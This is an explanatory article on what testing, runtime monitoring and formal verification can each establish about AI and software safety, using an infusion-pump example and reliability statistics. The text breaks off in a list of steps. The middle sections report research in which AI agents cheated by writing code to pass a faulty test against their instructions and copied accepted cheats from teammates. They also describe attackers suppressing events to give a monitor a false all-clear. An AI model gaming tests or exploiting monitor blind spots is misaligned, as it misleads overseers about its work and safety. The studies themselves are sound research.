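# Testing, runtime snapshot monitoring and formal verification: what each can establish about the safety of AI and software

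## What do testing, monitoring and formal verification each claim?

Testing, monitoring and formal verification are the three main ways of checking that a computer system does what it should. Testing means running the system on chosen cases and examining the results. Monitoring means attaching a second program that observes the system while it runs. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a model of the system meets a precise requirement in every case the model allows. Engineers apply these methods to aircraft, cars, medical devices and power plants, and now also to systems in which a neural network makes some of the decisions. All three can produce a result of "no violation", but that result means something different for each method.

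Proofs about programs became a field of research in the 1960s, after a few isolated examples in the 1940s. Dijkstra (1970) worked through several proofs in *Notes on Structured Programming*, where he also remarked that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. *Introduction to Runtime Verification*, by Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues, traces the research field that studies monitors to a workshop that began in 2001, though engineers had been monitoring systems under other names for much longer.

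### A pump, its traces and its requirements

Consider an imaginary infusion pump, a bedside device that feeds a drug into a patient's vein. A neural network chooses the flow rate from sensor readings and may change it at any moment. The pump has to meet two requirements:

- Requirement 1: the flow rate never exceeds 10 ml per hour.
- Requirement 2: the total volume delivered never exceeds 50 ml.

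A monitor reads the pump every 60 seconds.

Neither requirement implies the other. If the pump runs at a steady 10 ml per hour, which Requirement 1 permits, it reaches 50 ml after five hours, or 300 readings, and breaks Requirement 2 if it continues. A jump to 20 ml per hour for one minute breaks Requirement 1, although the pump delivers only a third of a millilitre in that minute.

Here, the pump's *state* at a given moment is its current rate r and the volume V delivered so far. A *trace* is the sequence of states or events in one run of the pump. *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) distinguishes a run, which may be infinite, from an execution, which is the finite beginning of a run that someone has observed.

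A *property* is a requirement that a trace either satisfies or breaks. Bartocci and colleagues treat it as a set of traces, so that Requirement 1 is the set of all traces in which the rate stays at or below 10. A *specification* is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do, and it picks out such a set. With t for the time since the pump started, the two specifications are:

- Requirement 1: r(t) ≤ 10 for every t ≥ 0.
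- Requirement 2: V(t) ≤ 50 for every t ≥ 0, where V(t) = ∫₀ᵗ r(s) ds.

The same property can be specified in English, in logic or as a state machine diagram. English is the riskiest of these because it can be ambiguous. For example, "flow rate" could mean the rate the network commands or the rate at which fluid leaves the needle, and these differ when the tube is blocked.

Someone also has to decide what the trace records. Bartocci and colleagues give the example of a traffic light that should turn red after green. If the trace also records pedestrians pressing the button, the sequence green, button, red can appear to violate this property even though the light behaved correctly. A trace can also record too little. For example, a pump log that holds only the commanded rates cannot reveal a leaking valve.

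Both requirements constrain the pump rather than the inside of the network, for a practical reason. Neural networks typically learn from labelled data, without any formal requirements, as Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues point out in the conference proceedings *Runtime Verification* (2023). A doctor can write down a limit even though nobody can write down the right rate for every patient at every moment.

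The limit in Requirement 1 may be wrong. If 10 ml per hour is too much for a small child, a pump can pass every check of the requirement and still harm that child. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Luckcuck, 2021) distinguishes verification, which compares a system with its specification, from validation, which checks whether the system serves its purpose.

### Some runs, this run, every run

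Testers choose which runs to examine. Leucker (2023) defines a test case as a finite sequence of inputs and expected outputs, and a test suite as a finite set of test cases. In a variant, the test case contains only inputs, and a *test oracle* checks the outputs. The oracle is a monitor attached for the test. Testers of the pump might feed the network a few thousand recorded or invented sequences of sensor readings and have an oracle check r and V throughout each run.

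A failed test is strong evidence that a system can violate a property, because it exhibits a run that does. A passed test shows only that the property held in that run. Any broader claim, such as how rare failures are, needs a statistical argument about how the testers chose the cases.

Testing every case is rarely possible. Dijkstra considered a circuit in his university's computer that multiplied two 27-bit integers. One multiplication took only some tens of microseconds, but testing all 2⁵⁴ possible pairs of inputs would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform a negligible fraction of those multiplications in its lifetime, but nobody knew in advance which ones, so its users needed all of them to be right. Dijkstra concluded that a convincing argument for a mechanism's correctness has to use its internal structure rather than treat it as a black box. Exhaustive testing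 is even less feasible for the pump, because its input is a whole history of sensor readings.

Monitoring examines runs that occur in real use. A *monitor* is a program that observes a running system and reports whether a property has been broken. Leucker and Schallhart define it more abstractly, as a device that reads a finite trace and yields a verdict. They describe monitoring as a passive form of testing and, when the monitor stays in the finished product, as "testing forever". Because a monitor observes the real system, it needs no model and can handle a component whose inner workings nobody can inspect. But it gives no information about runs that have not happened yet.

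Even for the current run, a clean report from a monitor checking a "never" requirement means only that no violation has occurred so far. If the pump has stayed below 10 ml per hour for two hours, it may still violate Requirement 1 in the next minute, so the monitor cannot declare the requirement satisfied. Leucker and Schallhart therefore argue for at least three verdicts: true, false and inconclusive. The monitors in *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) use the same three, named yes, no and end.

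The monitor may also not receive every event. In *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence*, Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues (2026) worked with a swarm of surveillance robots whose plans come from a large language model. They distinguish the true trace, which contains every event the robots emitted, from the stream that reached the monitor. Networks lose and delay messages, and an attacker can suppress them. A monitor that treats the received stream as the true trace can therefore give a *false all-clear*, reporting "no violation" when one has occurred.

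Formal verification covers every possible run, but of a model rather than the system itself. In *model checking*, a program searches every state that a (usually finite) model can reach for one that breaks the property. In *theorem proving*, a person derives the property from the model's definitions, now usually with software that checks each step. A model of the pump might describe the network's arithmetic, the motor and the range of sensor readings that a patient can produce. A proof then holds for every combination of readings within that range, including those that no tester would think of.

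To state the difference between the methods exactly, let P be the set of traces that satisfy the property, S the set of traces the real pump can produce, and M the set of the model's traces.

- Testers check that a handful of traces t₁, …, tₙ from S lie in P.
- A monitor checks the one trace from S that is now unfolding, or as much of it as the monitor can observe.
- A proof establishes that M ⊆ P: every trace of the model satisfies the property.

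A hospital wants to know that S ⊆ P, meaning that the real pump never breaks the requirement. The proof establishes this only if S ⊆ M also holds, meaning that the model includes everything the real pump can do. S ⊆ M is a claim about motors, tubes and patients, so it needs evidence from outside the proof. Luckcuck uses the term "reality gap" for the difference between design-time models of the environment and the real world, and calls the operating environment arguably the biggest external challenge in verifying autonomous systems.

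The methods also differ in how much computation they need. Checking one trace against a property is called a word problem, while checking all traces of a model is called language inclusion. Leucker and Schallhart note that for nondeterministic finite automata, a type of abstract machine, inclusion is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. The word problem is in the far easier class NLOGSPACE. Model checkers also face state explosion, because each component added to a model multiplies the number of states. A monitor mostly avoids this problem because it follows a single run.

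| Method | When engineers apply it | What a clean result means | What a bad result means | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Before release, and again after changes | The runs that someone tried satisfied the property | At least one run breaks the property | The oracle judges correctly, and the test set-up behaves like the real setting |
| Monitoring | During use, or afterwards on recorded logs | The observed part of this run contains no violation so far | This run has broken the property, and harm may already have followed | The readings are accurate, the monitor is correct, and nothing relevant escaped observation |
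| Formal verification | Usually before release, on a model or on program code | Every run of the model satisfies the property | A counterexample shows a run of the model that breaks the property; a failed proof attempt alone shows nothing | The model includes everything the real system can do, and the trusted base (whatever the proof relies on without proving it) is sound |

A counterexample from a model checker needs confirming, because a model can include behaviour that the real pump never shows. Engineers usually replay the counterexample on the device as a test.

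The methods can also be combined in other ways. A proof about the pump may rely on the assumption that the sensors never report a heart rate above some maximum, and Leucker and Schallhart recommend monitoring such assumptions at run time. Formal verification can also be applied to the monitor itself. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) presents a detector for systems in which several language-model agents share data. It searches a completed history of operations for faults such as a non-repeatable read, where an agent reads the same item twice and gets different values because another agent changed it between reads. A machine-checked proof shows that the detector is sound and complete with respect to its specification, meaning that it raises no false alarms and finds every specified fault in the history it receives. The proof does not cover the agents, which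 can still produce faulty histories.

### Snapshots, events and interventions

Bartocci and colleagues name two basic ways a monitor can observe a system: inspecting its state at a particular time, and recording its actions or changes of state as they happen. A *snapshot* is a reading of the system's state at one moment, and the *sampling period* is the time between two snapshots. The pump's monitor takes snapshots with a sampling period of 60 seconds. An event-triggered monitor for the same pump would run each time the network set a new rate, whether that happened twice an hour or fifty times a second.

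Most of the research literature deals with event-triggered monitors, but these can cause problems in real-time systems, where a correct answer that arrives late counts as a failure. In *Time-triggered Runtime Verification*, Bonakdarpour, Navabpour and Fischmeister explain that events arrive unevenly, so calls to the monitor come in bursts, and a burst can make the monitored program miss its deadlines. A sampling monitor, which runs at fixed intervals, takes a bounded and predictable share of computing time. In their experiments on a suite of real-time benchmark programs, the event-triggered monitors did produce such bursts, while the sampling monitor's overhead stayed bounded. But a sampling monitor can miss changes when a variable changes more than once between samples.

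Certification is another motive. *Copilot* (Pike, Goodloe and colleagues, 2010) presents a monitoring language for systems such as aircraft controls, unrelated to the coding assistants of that name. Inserting monitoring code into a certified program alters its timing and may force the manufacturer to certify it again. Copilot's monitors leave the source code unchanged and read the program's global variables on a schedule. In one example, which resembles the pump, an engine must shut off immediately if its temperature rises by more than 2.3 degrees within 0.2 seconds. The monitor samples the temperature every 0.1 seconds, a period chosen to fit the requirement's 0.2-second window, whereas neither of the pump's two requirements gives a reason to choose 60 seconds.

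Monitors also differ in how they can respond to a violation. In Leucker and Schallhart's strict sense of runtime verification, the monitor reports a verdict but does not change the run. Other designs let the monitor suppress an action, filter the inputs or inject its own action. Leucker and Schallhart give the example of a web server that its developers write to answer every request, with a separate monitor that checks whether the user has logged in. If not, corrective code shows a login screen instead of the document.

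Such a design depends on timing. In the synchronous arrangement that Bartocci and colleagues describe, the system pauses at each event until the monitor has processed it, which allows time to block an action before it takes effect. An asynchronous monitor runs alongside the system and slows it less, but it may detect a violation late. Intervention also adds a risk, because a mistaken verdict can cut off a drug that the patient needs. The monitor on the imaginary pump only sounds an alarm after a bad reading, and a nurse must then respond.

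## How much failure-free testing shows that a failure is rare?

A long series of passed tests supports a stronger claim than a single pass because it puts an upper limit on how often the system fails. To show that a failure is ten times rarer, testers need ten times as many tests without a failure. Showing that a system meets the failure rates regulators expect of aircraft would take hundreds of thousands of years of testing.

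### The 3/p rule

Suppose testers run the infusion pump through complete simulated treatments, and each treatment breaks Requirement 1 with the same unknown probability p. A treatment is clean, meaning it does not break the requirement, with probability 1 − p. If the treatments are independent, so that the result of one does not affect the others, n treatments are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

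After n clean treatments, testers can rule out the values of p that would have made such a series unlikely. At the customary 95% confidence level, they rule out every p for which a clean series has a probability of 5% or less:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

The last step uses ln 0.05 ≈ −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. At 95% confidence:

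- To show that fewer than 1 treatment in 100 fails, testers need 300 clean treatments.
- To show that fewer than 1 in a million fails, they need 3 million.
- To show that a system fails less than once in a billion hours (10⁻⁹ per hour), they need 3 billion clean hours, or about 342,000 years.

The 95% describes the testing procedure. If the true failure probability were p or higher, testers who followed this rule would accept the pump at most 5% of the time. The rule also allows no failures. If one run fails, testers need about 4.7/p runs in total, and if engineers then repair the pump, the earlier runs were tests of a different system.

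A common requirement for civil transport aircraft is a catastrophic failure rate of no more than 10⁻⁹ per hour. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, considered this reasonable. At that rate, a given critical system would have about a 10% chance of causing at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft carries many critical systems.

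The same arithmetic appears in industrial standards. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic and programmable safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), and its Annex D describes how to judge existing software from its operating history. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, tabulated how much history this approach requires for software that runs continuously:

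| Level | Failures per hour must be below | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence | Failure-free hours for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 460,000 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 4.6 million |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 46 million |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 460 million |

One unit would take about 34,000 years to run for 300 million hours. Ten thousand units could do it in three and a half years, but customers would already be relying on them by then. A function that acts only on demand, such as an emergency shutdown, needs much less testing. SIL 4 allows such a function one failure in 10,000 demands, so 30,000 demands without a failure are enough for 95% confidence.

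### Debugging records and duplicate programs

Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, examined in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) whether engineers could avoid such long tests. They considered a system that may fail with a probability of at most 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission, which is ten times stricter than 10⁻⁹ per hour. Such a system runs for 10¹⁰ hours on average before it fails, so testers running one copy would wait about 1.14 million years for a failure. With 10,000 copies they would still wait 114 years, and testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

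They found an exception. If a system receives one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, about 1.3 years of testing would be enough. But flight control software handles ten or more inputs per second, so testers cannot speed up its testing in this way.

A *reliability-growth model* is one possible shortcut. Engineers repair the program after each failure, fit a curve to the falling failure rates, and extrapolate to the repaired version. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment with six programs. In one of them, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 with one bug removed to 0.0008 with six removed. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the target, and the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Across the six programs, the projected wait for the last bug they would have to remove ranged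 from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini explained that debugging slows down so much because the faults that cause frequent failures show up early. Later faults take longer to find, and removing them improves reliability less. In the test records of a command and control system, total running time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. A repair can also introduce a new fault, which most growth models don't account for.

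Another possible shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the majority decide each output. Suppose each version gives a wrong output with probability 10⁻⁶. If the versions fail independently, the probability that at least two are wrong on the same output is about 3 × 10⁻¹². At one output per second, the system has about a 10⁻⁸ chance of failing in an hour, even though testers only had to examine versions that fail once in a million outputs. But if the versions tend to fail on the same inputs, the chance of a failure in an hour could be as high as 1%.

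The argument therefore depends on the versions failing independently, which testing cannot establish at this level of reliability. Butler and Finelli calculated that if two versions fail together once in ten million hours, testers would need more than 1,000 years for a reasonable chance of seeing it happen. Evidence from less reliable programs also counts against independence. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini say one likely cause is that some inputs are harder than others, so even teams that never communicate tend to go wrong on the same ones. Extra versions did improve reliability in such experiments, but multiplying the versions' failure probabilities does not give a reliable estimate of how often they fail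 together.

### What prior belief adds

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it, and the 3/p rule ignores that knowledge. Littlewood and Strigini therefore used Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it as results arrive. Two numbers, a and b, describe the prior in their model. After t₀ clean hours, the probability of surviving another t hours is

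R(t) = ((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))ᵃ.

For an observer who starts with no relevant knowledge, a = 1 and b = 0, so R(t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t), which equals one half when t = t₀. After 1,000 hours without a failure, this observer should give only even odds of another 1,000 without one.

A favourable prior has the same effect as extra hours of failure-free testing. With a = 1, the median time to failure after t₀ hours without a failure is b + t₀. An engineer who can test for 1,000 hours and wants a median of a million hours needs b = 999,000, so almost all of the final confidence comes from the prior.

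A prior that strong is hard to justify. A company might cite its development method's past success, but such records are short. If a method has succeeded in all of n projects, and the observer began with no opinion about it, the probability of success in the next project is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten still leave a 1 in 12 chance that the next system misses its target. Combining a good record with a long failure-free test gives more confidence than either alone, but in that analysis the improvement was far too small to reach 10⁻⁹.

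Littlewood and Strigini concluded that nobody could validate such levels for complex software before it went into use. They suggested designing the surrounding plant so that it does not need software this reliable. Draft British nuclear guidelines of the time, for example, did not let designers assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, which pushed them towards separate protection systems. (Under certain conditions, test evidence for a complex system can be multiplied with confidence in a simple guard.)

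In the retrospective newsletter article *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) judged that their basic message still held. Some requirements had become stricter. A proposed British reactor needed a protection system that failed at most once in a billion demands, compared with once in ten million for a reactor 20 years earlier. Cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests possible, but after a billion simulated demands, the main worry may be that the test equipment was wrong or that the oracle missed failures.

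The lowest failure rate that anyone can show depends on the system, the available evidence and the confidence required. They also rejected the common reading of their 1993 paper as setting a fixed limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵. They said that if they rewrote the paper, they would put more emphasis on confidence, since no claim about a failure rate is certain.

### When the arithmetic does not apply

The expression (1 − p)ⁿ uses the same failure probability p for every trial. This requires independent trials, a system that does not change, and test cases that follow the *operational profile*, the probability distribution of the situations the system meets in real use. The oracle must also catch every failure.

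Ladkin and Littlewood describe a client who offers an assessor 100 million failure-free hours as evidence for an operating system. That is more than twice what SIL 3 requires at 99% confidence, but the hours count only if inputs in the new installation will have the same distribution as inputs in the old ones. Even small differences can matter. Some critical software enters a maintenance mode when it receives a particular combination of inputs. Operating records normally leave this mode out, so a program with a perfect record may stop performing its function in a new plant that produces the combination. In another case, a developer told assessors that a program did not depend on GPS signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working as intended.

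Companies that run language models can approximate the operational profile from records of past use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes how OpenAI replays earlier conversations and has a new model write the next response. In a study of GPT-5.4, among types of misbehaviour whose frequency changed at least 1.5-fold, this method correctly predicted whether the frequency would rise or fall 92% of the time. But replaying conversations is still plain sampling, so detecting very rare behaviour requires a very large number of conversations.

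The assumption of an unchanged system is especially doubtful for AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps using tools and memory. An agent may act differently each time from the same starting point, but the 3/p rule still applies if the probability of failure stays fixed. That probability may change, because an agent's behaviour can drift as its memory fills up, its developer updates it or the services around it change. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 262 papers on validating such agents and found that only 14 focused on this kind of change over time.

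The assumption that test runs are independent can also be false. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems that included one faulty test, which correct code could not pass. An agent could submit correct code anyway, report the faulty test, or cheat by writing code just to pass that test, which the instructions forbade. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Other agents worked in teams and could read a record of their teammates' submissions, each labelled as accepted or rejected. Of those who saw a teammate's cheat labelled as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

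In one of these experiments, 9% of agents running OpenAI's GPT-4.1 cheated when the record contained no accepted cheat, and 86% did when it contained one. Two agents in a row would both cheat about 0.8% of the time (0.09 × 0.09) if they cheated independently, but nearly 8% of the time (0.09 × 0.86) if the second sees that the first one's cheat was accepted. No amount of testing agents one at a time would reveal this increase, because those tests never include a teammate's work.

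Claude Opus 5.5, however, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Cheating also varied with the task. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated on one problem, but on a second problem all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they do not show how often such a chain would start in ordinary use.

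### Getting more from each trial

When failures are rare, almost every trial in plain sampling passes and adds very little information. Several methods get more information from the same number of trials, but each needs extra data or assumptions.

Testers can use the failures they have already found to estimate the chance that the next session will reveal a new type of failure. If s types have appeared exactly once in n sessions, the *Good–Turing estimate* of this chance is s/n. With 12 such types in 10,000 sessions, the estimate is 0.12%.

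To see why this works, let pᵢ be the chance that a session shows type i. Testers miss type i in all n sessions with probability (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, so on average the chance that the next session shows an unseen type is the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ over all types. They see type i exactly once with probability npᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, so the average of s/n is the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. The second sum is only slightly larger than the first, so the estimate is slightly too high on average.

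*An Upper Bound on the Probability* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) proposes s/n as a guide for deciding when to release software. The paper stresses that developers need no separate operational profile, but this is only true because the reports come from real users and so already reflect how the software is used. Engineers already use the same estimate in fuzzing, where a program generates huge numbers of test inputs, but there it applies to the inputs the program generates rather than to real use.

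The Good–Turing estimate is an upper bound only on average. In a simulation with 20 equally common bugs and 25 reports, it averaged 29.3% against a true value of 27.7%, but it was at least as high as the true value in only 53% of samples. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a much weaker guarantee that holds for any distribution. For 10,000 sessions, it places the true value within about 5 percentage points of the estimate with 95% confidence, which is a very wide margin for an estimate of 0.12%. If all 10,000 sessions are failure-free, the Good–Turing estimate is zero, while the 3/p rule still allows a failure rate of up to 0.03%.

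*Importance sampling* makes failures more common on purpose and then corrects for having done so. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied it to language models, which can give a different answer each time someone repeats a question. They altered a model's internal activations so that it complied more readily with harmful requests, and sampled answers from the altered model. An answer that is 1,000 times as likely under the altered model as under the original then counts as a thousandth of an answer. If f(x) and g(x) are the probabilities of answer x under the original and altered models, and h(x) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, the estimate from k answers is

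(1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) f(xᵢ)/g(xᵢ).

These estimates matched those from plain sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Five hundred samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴, whereas under the 3/p rule it takes 30,000 answers without a failure just to show that the probability is below that level.

The same experiments showed how misleading a few samples can be. With one answer per request, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, responded harmfully to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. With 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. An ordinary paraphrase of one request also raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from about 1 in 7 million to 1 in 700, so an accurate estimate for one wording is a poor guide to other wordings. The method also needs access to the model's weights, and it relies on another language model to judge which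 answers are harmful.

Testers can also concentrate on inputs that tend to cause failures. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) does this for models that make very few mistakes, and reports standard errors of about 1% of the estimate for error rates between 0.1% and 0.01%. The method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) requires only a model's responses. It starts with random prompts, keeps those that produce the most extreme responses, generates variations on them and repeats. If each of three steps keeps the top 10%, the final group represents 0.1% of the original distribution. With as few as 200 evaluations, the method could estimate how often a model produces an excessively long response. But the prompts come from an artificial distribution, so the results are useful for comparing models but do not show how often users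 will encounter the problem.

Extrapolation estimates the risk from inputs that nobody has tried. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured the probability p that each test query produces a given harmful output. They converted each p to a score, −log(−log p), and fitted a straight line to the ten highest scores. In many cases, the expected highest score among n queries rises roughly linearly with log n, so extending the line gives an estimate of the highest p in a much larger set of queries.

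When 900 queries were used to forecast the worst among 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of sample sizes, 72% were. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous kind of error because it understates the risk. Accuracy within a factor of ten is enough to warn a developer that a behaviour will probably appear after release, but it is much too coarse for certifying an aircraft. The forecasts covered at most a thousand times as many queries as the test set. They also assume that later queries come from the same distribution, which is false when someone deliberately searches for a harmful query.

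### Driverless cars

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied the 3/p rule to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*. American roads then had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars did no worse, a fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. It would take 100 cars about twelve and a half years to cover that distance, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. The required mileage once looked out of reach, but a company has since driven most of it.

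Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven more than 270 million miles by the end of June 2026. It reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, regardless of who was at fault, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths.

The first percentage is based on many more crashes. It corresponds to 841 fewer crashes, which implies that Waymo's cars had about 185 where human drivers would have had over 1,000. For serious crashes, Waymo's figures up to March 2026 gave a reduction of 94%, or 47 crashes, which implies about 3 where human drivers would have had 50. Because 3 is such a small count, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 82% to 99%, even if the human figure is exact. This is still strong evidence that Waymo's cars have had fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had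 in the places where the cars operate.

Deaths alone are too rare for such a comparison. At the 2016 national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths in 270 million miles, so even a record with no deaths would fall just short of 95% confidence.

The rule's assumptions matter here too. Quartz (2026) reported that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance, so the results may not carry over to other roads. Waymo also keeps updating its software, and after each update someone has to judge how many of the earlier miles still count as evidence.

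## What does a monitor that looks only at intervals see, and what does it miss?

Failure counts like Waymo's depend on someone noticing each failure. People rarely miss a serious crash, but a pump can exceed its rate limit for three seconds and return to normal without anyone noticing. A monitor that takes snapshots will probably miss such a breach too. It misses a breach when the system returns to an allowed state before the next snapshot, so how often this happens depends on how long breaches last and how far apart the snapshots are.

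### Brief breaches and lasting ones

An *excursion* is a period a system spends in a forbidden state before returning to an allowed one. Suppose an excursion lasts d seconds, the monitor takes a snapshot every T seconds, and the excursion is equally likely to begin at any point between two snapshots. If d is shorter than T, a snapshot falls within the excursion only if the excursion begins less than d seconds before it. The probability of detection is therefore d/T, which reaches 1 when d equals T.

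A monitor that samples every 60 seconds has a 3/60, or 5%, chance of catching a three-second breach of Requirement 1. The probability that it misses all of n separate breaches is 0.95ⁿ, so the pump would have to break its limit 59 times for the monitor to have a 95% chance of catching at least one breach. The size of the breach doesn't affect these odds, so three seconds at 500 ml per hour is as hard to detect as three seconds at 11 ml per hour.

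This calculation assumes that the breaches are not in step with the snapshots. If the network recalculates the dose at the start of every minute and overshoots for three seconds each time, the monitor detects either every breach or none, depending on when in the minute it takes its reading.

Snapshots are better at measuring how much time a system spends in violation. On average, the share of snapshots that show a violation equals the share of time the system is in violation, whether the violations are few and long or many and short. A pump that exceeds its limit for three seconds every hour is over the limit 1/1,200 of the time, so a monitor that takes a snapshot every 60 seconds will catch a violation about once every 20 hours. That rate is useful for finding a recurring fault, but not for protecting a patient whom a single violation could injure.

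Requirement 2 is different because the total volume delivered never falls. Once it passes 50 ml it stays above 50 ml, so the next snapshot must show the breach, at most 60 seconds later. At 10 ml per hour, the pump delivers no more than a sixth of a millilitre in that time. (A monitor that has to prevent the breach must act before the limit, with a safety margin that depends on the sampling period.)

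Volume readings can also reveal some breaches of the rate limit. If the volume rises by more than a sixth of a millilitre between two snapshots a minute apart, the average rate was above 10 ml per hour, so the pump must have exceeded that rate at some point. But a short breach may not raise the average above the limit. A pump that runs at 5 ml per hour for 57 seconds and at 20 ml per hour for three seconds delivers less than 0.1 ml in that minute.

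A more reliable solution is to add a component that records the highest rate since the treatment began. This figure never falls, so a single snapshot shows whether there was an earlier breach. But the component has to observe the rate continuously, which the snapshot monitor was meant to avoid.

### How long a lasting failure stays hidden

A *stable property* is a condition that stays true once it has become true. Chandy and Lamport (1985), in *Distributed Snapshots*, give the example of deadlock, in which several programs wait for one another and none can continue. "More than 50 ml delivered" is also stable, as long as nobody resets the counter between snapshots. Accurate snapshots may detect a stable failure late, but they cannot miss it. The delay is at most T, the interval between snapshots, and averages T/2 if the failure begins at a random time.

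Engineers use the same reasoning for safety equipment that stands idle until an emergency, such as a shutdown valve. A valve can seize without any visible sign, so engineers operate it at regular intervals, in what they call a *proof test*. Suppose such hidden failures occur at a rate λ and the tests are T hours apart. The chance of a failure in one interval is about λT if this number is small, and the valve then stays broken for T/2 hours on average. The valve's average unavailability, meaning the share of time in which it would not work, is therefore

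U ≈ λT × (T/2) / T = λT/2.

With one hidden failure per million hours and yearly tests (T = 8,760 hours), U is 0.0044, so the valve would fail in about one emergency in 230. Monthly tests would reduce this to about one in 2,700.

The formula assumes that each test finds every failure and that engineers repair the valve at once. Suppose instead that yearly tests find 90% of failures, and the other 10% stay hidden until someone replaces the valve after 20 years. The average unavailability is then

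10⁻⁶ × (0.9 × 8,760 + 0.1 × 175,200) / 2 ≈ 0.013,

which is almost three times as high. Most of that comes from the failures that the test cannot find, so testing more often would help much less than improving the test.

A second valve helps, but slightly less than squaring the average probability that one valve is broken would suggest. If engineers test both valves on the same day, both are most likely to be broken just before the next test. The average probability that both are broken is therefore (λT)²/3 rather than (λT)²/4, even if the valves fail independently.

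The formula also fails for faults that come and go. If a valve sticks only on freezing nights and works again by morning, a yearly test in July will never find the fault.

### Snapshots of several machines

A snapshot can capture the whole state of one pump at once, but usually not that of several machines, because the machines have no common clock and each can record only its own state and the messages it sends and receives. Readings taken at slightly different times can combine into a state that the machines could never have been in together.

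Chandy and Lamport illustrate this with two processes that pass a single token back and forth. The processes could be two pumps, and the token permission to run. Suppose a monitor records the first pump while it holds the token, then records the connection between the pumps while the token is on its way to the second. The combined record shows two tokens. If the monitor instead records the connection before the first pump sends the token, and both pumps while the token is on its way, the record shows no token. A lost token is a stable failure, so this snapshot would cause a false alarm about a condition that snapshots are supposed to detect reliably.

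Their solution uses a special message called a marker:

1. One process records its own state and immediately sends a marker along each of its outgoing channels, before any further messages.
2. When a process receives its first marker, it records its own state, records the channel that brought the marker as empty, and sends markers along its own outgoing channels.
3. For each of its other incoming channels, it records the messages that arrive after it recorded its state and before that channel's marker. These are the messages that were in transit.

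The Chandy-Lamport snapshot method requires channels that lose no messages and deliver them in order. Even then, the system may never have been in the recorded state. But Chandy and Lamport proved that the system could have reached the recorded state from the state in which recording began, and could then have reached the state in which recording ended.

A stable property, such as deadlock, stays true once it becomes true. If it is true in the recorded state, it is still true when recording ends. If it is false in the recorded state, it was false when recording began. A report of "no deadlock" therefore applies to the start of the snapshot, and a deadlock may have developed by the end. Neither conclusion follows for an unstable property, such as two pumps briefly exceeding a combined rate limit, because the recorded state may show a breach that never happened or miss one that did.

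### The longest safe sampling period

Snapshots can still detect every excursion if the sampling period is no longer than the shortest excursion. For an ordinary program, engineers can calculate a suitable period from the code. A variable keeps its value until the program executes an instruction that changes it, so Bonakdarpour and colleagues define the longest safe sampling period as the shortest time between two such instructions. If the pump's software needs at least 20 milliseconds between two changes of the flow rate, a monitor that reads the rate every 20 milliseconds, 3,000 times as often as the monitor with the 60-second period, will not miss a value.

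They calculate the period in four steps:

1. Draw the program's *control-flow graph*, in which each node is a block of instructions and each arrow shows which block can come next. Label each arrow with the shortest time that the block it leaves can take.
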